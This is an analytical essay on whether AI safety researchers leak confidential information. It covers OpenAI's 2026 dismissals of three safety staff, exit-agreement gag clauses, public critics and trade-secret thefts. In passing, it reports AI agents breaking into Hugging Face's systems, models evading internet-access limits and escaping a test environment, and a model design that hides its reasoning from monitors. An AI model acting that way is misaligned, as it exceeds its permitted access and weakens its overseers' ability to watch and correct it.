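The company also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations, but it did not connect the dismissals to the evaluator METR or to METR's inquiry. It told Huo that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

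OpenAI also gave Huo an internal memo, which an unnamed research leader had shared with staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three made to the company and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. This makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted to punish the three for their stated views. Managers may still have disliked how they acted on those views, which is closer to what the three allege.

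### Three people, three explanations

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each describe a different reason for their dismissal.

Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined internal OpenAI records for the inquiry, and METR published a report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and did not tell him what he had said wrong, or when. He answered that talking to METR was his job.

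In the letter the three add that this kind of investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its policies while the work went on. They say Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying he followed them, and he could still have sent a message that broke a rule OpenAI set later or had not made clear. METR declined to comment when Huo asked about the firings.

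Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated grounds a pretext and thought OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

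Even if Balesni did everything he describes, his work risked revealing information to rivals. Companies that want to agree on limits to a technique have to discuss the technique, and a rival can learn something from which limits OpenAI's representative thinks are worth negotiating. Someone has to decide how much detail to remove, and Balesni and a security officer could disagree in good faith about whether an edited document still revealed too much.

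Wang, whose case did not involve outside organisations, says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared unlabelled in her own inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI's first statement used the word "accessing", which fits this episode, but the company has not given its own account of it.

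If Wang's account is accurate, it is hard to call what she did a breach, because she passed nothing on and reported the mistake herself. If she instead went looking through the executive's mail, she mishandled information even if she told nobody what she found. OpenAI should be able to check this allegation more easily than the others, because server logs would probably show how many messages she opened and when she first complained to IT.

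### The article about Astra

The investigation that ended in the dismissals reportedly began after *The Information* published an article on 1 September 2026 about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. According to *Free Press Journal*'s summary of a later *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of design details and set out to find the source.

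In September OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research.

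Redwood took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, so some contact with its staff was authorised, but that would not have covered every subject, least of all the design of an unreleased model. The deleted messages are also hard to interpret. An employee who was leaking would want them to disappear, but so would one who worried about hackers getting into the phone, as many people in AI safety do. Deletion also removes evidence that could clear an innocent person. An employer can fairly object to staff discussing work on a channel that leaves no record, and might well forbid it, but the use of disappearing messages does not show what anyone wrote.

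The three deny being the source for the article and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had every reason not to leak the information, because the leak undermined their own work on limits that would apply across companies. They do not explain how, but other companies may be less willing to hold back from a technique once they read that a competitor has used it to build a better model. Companies may also stop talking frankly to each other if what they say could end up in the press.

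An investigator could easily have reasoned instead that these three seemed to gain from the article, because it publicized a threat to monitorability, which they had campaigned inside OpenAI to protect. Their conviction can be read as a motive to leak or to stay silent, and neither reading is evidence about who spoke to the reporters.

In the letter, the three also respond to rumours inside the company that they had shared a memo written for the board. They write that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it. They deny telling the press about their dismissals.

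### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings and OpenAI's security incidents. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Another question was whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November.

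The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. The lawmakers thereby treated a disputed allegation as fact. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They describe their contacts with METR and other companies as ordinary work that their managers knew about, not as reports of wrongdoing.

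According to the same letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's report does not identify the two employees. If the account is right, people inside OpenAI raised a serious concern with their superiors without success, and one would expect pressure to leak in that situation. But nothing connects this episode to the three dismissals.

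OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the lawmakers by early December 2026. By then, no admission, court finding or released document had shown what, if anything, the three disclosed.

### Comparing the two episodes

| Person | Record before dismissal | Allegation | Reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2023 essay on the neglect of alignment; superalignment team | Leaking; a sensitive line in a document | The line was already public; the memo to the board was a major reason | He sent a document to outside researchers |
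| Izmailov | Co-author of a technical safety paper | Leaking, with no details | None reported | Nothing beyond the report of his firing |
| Korbak | Alignment research; monitorability paper | Mishandling information; how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | He was METR's technical contact |
| Balesni | Founding member of Apollo Research; monitorability paper | Mishandling information; too much contact with outside groups | He removed sensitive details, and senior staff supported the work | He shared edited materials with outsiders |
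| Wang | Policy report; UK government team; the term "pacing" | Mishandling information; an executive's email | IT left the access on, and she reported the mistake | She opened a sensitive email by accident, by her own account |

In both years, much of the disagreement is about what counted as normal practice. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that colleagues at the time regarded such sharing as normal. Korbak says much the same about his dealings with METR. All three claim to have followed the company's rules as people then understood them, and none claims that the stakes were high enough to justify overriding those rules.

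On the argument that conviction leads people to break promises, an employee knows that disclosure is forbidden and decides to disclose anyway. If the researchers are telling the truth, none of them made that decision, and they were dismissed because the limits were unclear or changing. If they are not, they may have knowingly broken the rules and later described what they did as customary. An employee might also fall between these cases, sharing too much with people in the same small field without considering whether the contract allowed it.

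OpenAI's own practice made it harder for employees to tell what they could share with outside evaluators. In 2026 it let outsiders examine internal records, and on 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired the man who had handled its main relationship with an independent evaluator. These actions are compatible, since a company can open its records to METR and still forbid an employee to share certain information with it. But employees who worked with METR every day would have needed to know what they could share, and the three say the policies were still being developed.

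The 2024 allegation against Aschenbrenner concerned one document, and the public argument focused on one line of it. In 2026, OpenAI has alleged repeated violations by three people without describing any of the alleged violations. If they took place, repeated violations would be a stronger case than a single disputed line. But outsiders have less information about the 2026 allegations, because Aschenbrenner at least reported what the disputed line was about.

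### Why a dismissal is weak evidence of a breach

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a company can usually dismiss an employee without proving misconduct. Unlike a court deciding whether someone is liable for disclosing secrets, the company does not have to hear both sides or apply a standard of proof. OpenAI describes its reason as a loss of trust, but managers can lose trust in someone who leaked, was careless, or merely looks likely to leak.

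A dismissal is stronger evidence of a breach if the company rarely fires people who did nothing wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of a lab's 100 safety researchers commit a breach and the company catches and dismisses three of them. If it also wrongly dismisses 3% of the other 95, or about three people, a dismissed researcher is roughly as likely to be innocent as guilty. If it wrongly dismisses only 0.5% of them, about 86% of those dismissed are guilty. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these two rates is closer to the company's own.

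OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence either way. A company might stay vague because its case is weak, but it might also do so with a strong case, because describing a leaked design would spread it further and former employees can sue over what an employer says about them. The denials are also weak evidence, since people who leaked would probably deny it too. The three described particular events, such as the requests to IT, which counts slightly in their favour because OpenAI has the records and could contradict them.

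Employers sometimes settle whether a breach occurred by releasing the message or document, or by proving their case in court. OpenAI has done neither for any of the five allegations in the two episodes, so no breach has been established. But OpenAI has seen evidence that the public has not, and it may be right about some or all of the allegations.

### How suspicion could produce these cases

An investigation of the Astra article would sensibly begin with people who knew about the design, cared about the subject and talked to outsiders. Safety researchers who worked on monitorability met all three criteria. But starting with them affects what the company is likely to find.

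Suppose three in ten employees have at least one message on their phones that a strict reader could call a violation, and most of these violations are trivial. An investigator who reads the phones of three randomly chosen employees has about a 66% chance of finding something against at least one of them, even if none of them leaked anything. If the company reads only the phones of known safety advocates, all the violations it finds will belong to safety advocates. OpenAI's public explanations fit this pattern fairly well. The search reportedly began with a leak to the press, but the researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave them were contact with METR, contact with safety organisations and an executive's inbox. The explanations also fit a real pattern of misconduct that the company discovered only when it looked.

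Jobs that involve more contact with outsiders also carry more risk of a breach. Suppose that one in every 500 messages to outsiders contains something the company later decides should not have been shared. An employee who sends 1,000 messages to outsiders a year would make about two mistakes a year, while an engineer who sends ten would make one about every fifty years. The first employee would appear to breach confidentiality a hundred times as often, even though both are equally careful with each message.

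People who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs that involve such contact, and this alone could make conviction appear to predict breaches. To separate the effect of conviction from the effect of the job, researchers would have to compare worried and unworried employees who do the same liaison work. The cases of Korbak and Balesni don't allow that comparison, because their concern about monitorability was much of the reason they had those jobs.

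Clearer rules would make future cases easier to judge. The three recommended, among other things, that OpenAI set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, and the research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations in a memo. If the company publishes such rules and then dismisses someone for breaking one, it could name the rule without revealing the confidential information, and the employee could no longer defend the conduct as common practice.

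## Resignations, exit agreements and public warnings

Other safety researchers have resigned from AI companies and then criticised them under their own names. These people have strong convictions, usually know secrets, and no longer have a job to lose by revealing them. If strong concern about AI makes people leak, some of them should have leaked. But until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI risked losing a large amount of money by criticising it, so we can learn very little from the silence of people who left before then.

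### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, a share in the company's value that vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. Former employees lost their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days of leaving, though staff tended to assume it was theirs for good. The holding company that managed the equity set this condition in its founding documents, which Sam Altman signed in April 2023.

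A general release is a promise not to bring legal claims against an employer. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay, and someone who has signed one can still criticise the company. But the release that OpenAI sent to departing staff also contained lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses. To keep their equity, employees therefore had to give up the right to criticise the company as well as the right to sue it, and they could still lose the equity if they later broke the agreement.

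Signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. If a reporter asked why they had left, they could not say that an agreement kept them from answering. They also could not warn colleagues still at OpenAI about what they would face when they left. An outsider who heard no complaints about OpenAI from former staff might have concluded that they were content.

The company also gave people little time to sign. In at least two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, although the founding documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a representative said the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative said that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

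One former employee declined the first version and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then changed the papers, threatening instead to exclude anyone who did not sign from future tender offers, the occasional equity sales that the company arranged. Because OpenAI was private, staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for these sales. The former employee would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

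In an ordinary severance deal, a company pays extra for a promise of silence, but OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told the news site Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### How the terms became public

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, on a forum for people who worry about AI risk. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, risking equity that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

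Because Kokotajlo had not signed an exit agreement, he was one of the few former employees who could talk about that choice without breaking one. He confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing, and he did not need to leak anything to do so. A hiring manager could have correctly predicted his defiance from his forum posts, but would have been wrong to expect him to leak confidential information.

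Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement in an article on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, roughly when Kokotajlo was leaving.

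Piper's second article, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that the executives hadn't known about the terms. She published company documents containing explicit threats to the equity, and Altman and Kwon had signed some of the provisions, according to Gizmodo's account of her reporting. Altman could have signed without reading closely, but he could no longer deny any connection to the terms.

OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause bound both sides. On 23 May it told former staff in writing that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he had still risked losing it, because he could not have known in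 April that the company would reverse its policy.

OpenAI did not clearly give up its other source of leverage, control over whether former employees could sell their equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they went to work, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that as of July 2025 the company still had the power to bar former staff from selling and had not disavowed it. Because OpenAI had not promised to keep allowing sales, a critic with millions in unsold equity might well worry about being barred from selling.

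### Who leaked the documents?

Kokotajlo's refusal was public, but Piper's reporting also relied on hundreds of pages that people had passed to her in secret. Former employees supplied the founding documents, and somebody gave her Kwon's message to staff. These were leaks under the definitions used here, but they count as breaches only if the duty of secrecy was valid.

It is doubtful that sharing the exit agreements was a breach of confidentiality. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, ruled that employers may not offer ordinary employees severance agreements that broadly forbid them to criticise the company or disclose the agreement's terms. The ruling did not protect managers. An ordinary researcher who showed Piper the agreement therefore had a decent argument that no valid duty forbade it. That argument is harder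 to apply to an internal message from an executive, and whoever forwarded Kwon's message may well have committed a breach.

The sources of the leaks have stayed anonymous, so it is not known whether they had written about AI risk. They might have been safety researchers who wanted their colleagues to be free to speak. Anger about money would explain the leaks just as well, because the threat to equity affected everyone at OpenAI who owned some, including engineers who had never thought about extinction.

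The documents also made it harder for Altman to call the clause an oversight, which Kokotajlo's open criticism alone had not done. An employee deciding whether to leak in future could reasonably conclude that leaking documents gets results within a week.

### The complaint to the SEC, and Anthropic's own clauses

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break this rule with a contract it never enforces, because the wording alone may deter an employee from reporting.

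The whistleblowers complained that the agreements' non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also said staff had to keep the agreements secret and waive the financial rewards Congress created for people who report securities violations. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

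The complainants did not give their names publicly. They had information that OpenAI wanted to keep private and took it to a regulator with authority over the matter, which is the route the law protects. They would not appear in a count of public critics or a count of breaches.

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and have presented their company as more careful, also used non-disparagement terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there in mid-2024 that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against people who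 wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's because an employee who refused them would lose severance pay, which they had not yet earned. Still, for several years some of the people who knew most about the two companies could not say what they thought, and outsiders did not know who these people were.

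### The critics of 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and both resigned in mid-May 2024. On the day of Piper's first article, Leike gave his reasons on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, as Fortune (2024) reported. He also complained that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, as Lawfare pointed out, so he was in effect claiming that the company was neglecting a promise.

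The shortage of computing power was the most specific thing Leike disclosed. He gave no figures and described no unreleased model, though as joint head of a major research team he must have known a great deal about both. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Less than two weeks later Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, where his knowledge of OpenAI's methods would have been valuable. OpenAI does not appear to have accused him of misusing that knowledge.

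Sutskever left on friendlier terms. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). He may have been sincere, but OpenAI's standard exit papers still forbade criticism at that time, so praise from anyone who left then is hard to interpret.

William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, left in February 2024. In September he testified at a public Senate subcommittee hearing that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The company had not announced these weaknesses, and the disclosure was embarrassing. If he had revealed a trade secret, the federal immunity would have given him little protection because he was speaking in public.

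Saunders gave no technical details of the weaknesses and spoke of them in the past tense, so a thief would have learned little. This fits the distinction he had drawn between trade secrets and other confidential information when he explained the *Right to Warn* letter. A strict employer could object that he still revealed something confidential, but OpenAI does not appear to have objected.

Kokotajlo became the most prominent of the group, and he too offered few specifics. In June 2024, his one concrete complaint concerned Microsoft, which some employees thought had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that the critics gave few details because their agreements with OpenAI forbade them to say more. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI,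 and that the others had left individually rather than as part of a plan.

The Bing story is the closest Kokotajlo came to disclosing a secret, because it concerned a partner's unannounced test and what employees thought of it. OpenAI could probably have argued that it was confidential. The staffing figures are less sensitive, because anyone could have estimated them from public profiles with some effort.

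In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, also resigned (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He said one reason was that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. He gained more freedom to speak by resigning rather than by breaking the rules while he still had access.

### Suchir Balaji and copyright

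Meyer's article also covered Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. Balaji worked there for nearly four years and helped gather the internet data used to train GPT-4. He came to believe that training on copyrighted work in order to compete with it was illegal, and he left in August 2024. In October he told the *New York Times* that anyone who shared his belief had to leave the company.

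Balaji published his legal reasoning on his own website. He argued that products like ChatGPT compete with the sources they learn from, which counts against the defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. A reader could assess this argument without seeing anything confidential. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected the practice. It does not appear to have accused him of leaking.

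The *New York Times* was suing OpenAI over the same issue, and in November its lawyers named Balaji as someone likely to have relevant documents. A court can order people to hand over confidential material in a lawsuit, so evidence may come out without anyone breaking a valid duty of confidentiality. Balaji died later that month, aged 26. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

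Balaji's objection was unrelated to the risk of AI killing people. A lab that searched applicants' essays for signs that they feared a catastrophe would have had no reason to flag him, although he became one of his employer's most damaging critics. Employees can also have strong moral convictions about privacy, military contracts or the treatment of workers, and any of these could lead to a resignation or a leak.

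### From court filings to a viral post

Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI two months earlier. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. His announcement was about the whole industry, and he made his case without using confidential information.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler and Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, added a declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that he called Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov could hardly have raised the subject before the leaks to Vox, but by the time of the filing the agreements were public,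 and he could make the accusation in court under his own name.

At least four more senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned publicly within a week in February 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter that was mostly about values. He described a world in several interconnected crises and said he had felt constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which was public, and argued in the *New York Times* that users had told the chatbot things they would not tell an advertiser.

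On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

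Coxon mainly disclosed what his colleagues believed. This could have been a betrayal of private conversations, but several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, promptly echoed his warning in public, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anthropic's leaders had also spoken about such risks for years. The opinion was not a secret, though most of the public had apparently not heard it put so bluntly.

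Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic after only four months. If none of it had vested, as would be usual that early at a start-up, he lost equity he would have earned by staying, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned. Coxon's loss may still have been large, given how fast the company was growing.

He also lost credibility with at least one lawmaker. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine themselves. That kind of response gives a critic an incentive to back up his claims with internal documents, but Coxon instead agreed to testify in October at a public hearing of the New York City Council. Anthropic was sending the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities to the same hearing. The Council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward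 and was proposing to give them a share of any fines resulting from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

### David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports

Of all these people, David Robinson probably knew the most relevant secrets. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In these reports, known as system cards, a company tells the public what tests it ran on a model and what it found. The people who write them decide what to include, so they will usually have seen results that were not published.

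Robinson left in late September 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI's approach of releasing models, finding problems and then improving its safeguards would become more dangerous as AI systems grew more capable of acting alone. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He believed new rules would not be enough because the problem was the company's culture.

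His main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was already public. He also mentioned models getting around limits on their internet access, and OpenAI had announced that summer that its models had broken out of a test environment. He could presumably have made a stronger case with unpublished test results, but he relied on public incidents.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A spokesperson confirmed Robinson's departure and described his past roles. The same Yicai report, *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), also carried OpenAI's explanation that it had dismissed three other safety researchers over their handling of sensitive material. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI therefore publicly accused other safety staff of mishandling information, but it does not appear to have accused him.

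Robinson's public record before he joined OpenAI would not have suggested to a manager in 2023 that he feared catastrophe. His 2022 book on accountability, *Voices in the Code*, describes how patients and surgeons helped design the algorithm that decides who receives donated kidneys in the United States. He seems to have reached his stronger view of AI risk while working at the company, so no search of his earlier writing could have detected it.

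### Did anyone reveal a secret?

| Person | Main concern | Most specific disclosure | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Reckless race to AGI | Employees' belief that Microsoft released an untested model | Put nearly $2 million of equity at risk |
| Leike, 2024 | Products put ahead of safety | His team's shortage of computing power | Left a senior post; soon joined a rival |
| Saunders, 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Past security weaknesses, without technical details | Left his job |
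| Balaji, 2024 | Copyright | His work gathering training data | Left his job |
| Adler, 2025 | Reckless race to AGI | Nothing specific | Left his job |
| Markov, 2025 | Altman's honesty | What Altman told staff about exit terms | None reported; already worked for a rival |
| Coxon, 2026 | Human extinction | His colleagues' fears | Left his job and gave up equity |
| Robinson, 2026 | Careless culture | Incidents already public | Left his job |

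None of the employers appears to have accused any of these eight people of revealing a secret. Saunders and Kokotajlo came closest to revealing one, with remarks about past security weaknesses and an untested model. A company might have complained privately, or decided that suing a well-known critic would draw more attention to the criticism. OpenAI had particular reason to avoid making accusations after the embarrassment of May 2024, but its statements about the 2026 dismissals suggest that it is sometimes willing to accuse safety researchers in public.

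This record supports the prediction that people with strong convictions can be trusted with secrets, and counts against the view that fear of extinction overrides every promise. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his wealth to keep his freedom to criticise, then used it mostly to give opinions. Leike and Robinson also revealed far less than they had seen.

This would be more surprising if we knew they had been tempted to leak. The argument that high stakes justify a leak applies to someone who knows a secret whose release could prevent a disaster. These critics may have known such secrets and kept them, or the alarming facts may already have been public, leaving nothing worth leaking. Coxon's warning was about where the industry was heading, and a leaked test result might have added little to it. Most of the eight also spoke after they had left, when they could no longer see new internal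 material.

Eight people are also too few to rule out a fairly high breach rate. Even if one in ten people like them committed a breach that the employer made public, a random group of eight would contain no such case 43% of the time.

These eight are also not a random sample, because they were selected for speaking under their own names. Someone who leaks a memo and keeps quiet will not be on the list, whatever that person believes about AI. In a hypothetical company, 100 employees have public safety convictions and 900 do not. Of the 100, eight resign and criticise the company openly, and two others secretly send documents to reporters. Nine of the 900 also secretly send documents to reporters. The employees with public convictions leak at twice the rate of their colleagues, 2% against 1%, but a study of the eight open critics would find no leaks.

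The same person can also criticise the company openly in an essay and privately give documents to a reporter. Within days of Leike's post complaining about a lack of computing power, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given his team the 20% it had promised. Those sources have not been publicly identified. They could have been frustrated safety researchers, people in other departments, or former staff with a grudge. To find out whether people who leak tend to have public convictions, researchers would have to start with leaks whose source is known and look at what that person had said publicly beforehand.

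## Leaks and thefts by other insiders

The best-documented breach by an AI company's employee is a theft from Google, which neither the prosecutors nor the defence attributed to worry about AI. The other known cases range from an alleged theft of source code to leaks that nobody has traced. Safety is not the obvious explanation for any of these cases, and outsiders usually learn little about the motive.

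### Thefts with a commercial motive

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. From the spring of 2022 to the spring of 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. According to Law360's trial summary, *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed the marks identifying Google as the author, which let the text get past the company's security systems.

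The trade secrets covered Google's custom chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that links them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). A rival could use such material to build a better data centre, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted to warn the public about AI.

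Prosecutors told the jury that Ding acted out of greed, and they had substantial evidence of a commercial motive. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was founding his own Chinese company, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. An FBI agent testified that Ding had also used a fake email account to pose as a Google vice president whom he had listed as a business reference.

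The government alleged that Ding also wanted to help China. In late 2023 he applied to a state-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent, and wrote that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the more serious offence of stealing them to benefit a foreign government.

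Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had objected that prosecutors were inferring what Ding wanted in April from what he did in September or October. Ding had finished uploading the documents by the time he applied to the Shanghai programme. He may have planned all along to work with the state, or he may have written what officials wanted to read because he needed backers.

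The two sides also disputed the harm. The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone. A defence expert testified that the documents had minimal value to competitors and would not let anyone replicate Google's technology, though the prosecution called its own witnesses to show that the documents were extremely valuable. Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

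On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and Beijing objected on behalf of the five Chinese companies affected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

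Elon Musk's company xAI has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing something potentially more valuable, its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train its chatbot, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares the same day, and he resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

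According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. The company also says he admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. If xAI describes the document accurately, the breach is close to established. But Li has since denied wrongdoing, and xAI is not a neutral source on what he confessed because it is suing him.

In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. Judge Rita Lin left open how much of this Li, who also faced a criminal investigation, could refuse under his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The order means that the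 judge saw enough evidence to impose temporary restrictions before any trial, but it does not settle whether Li stole anything.

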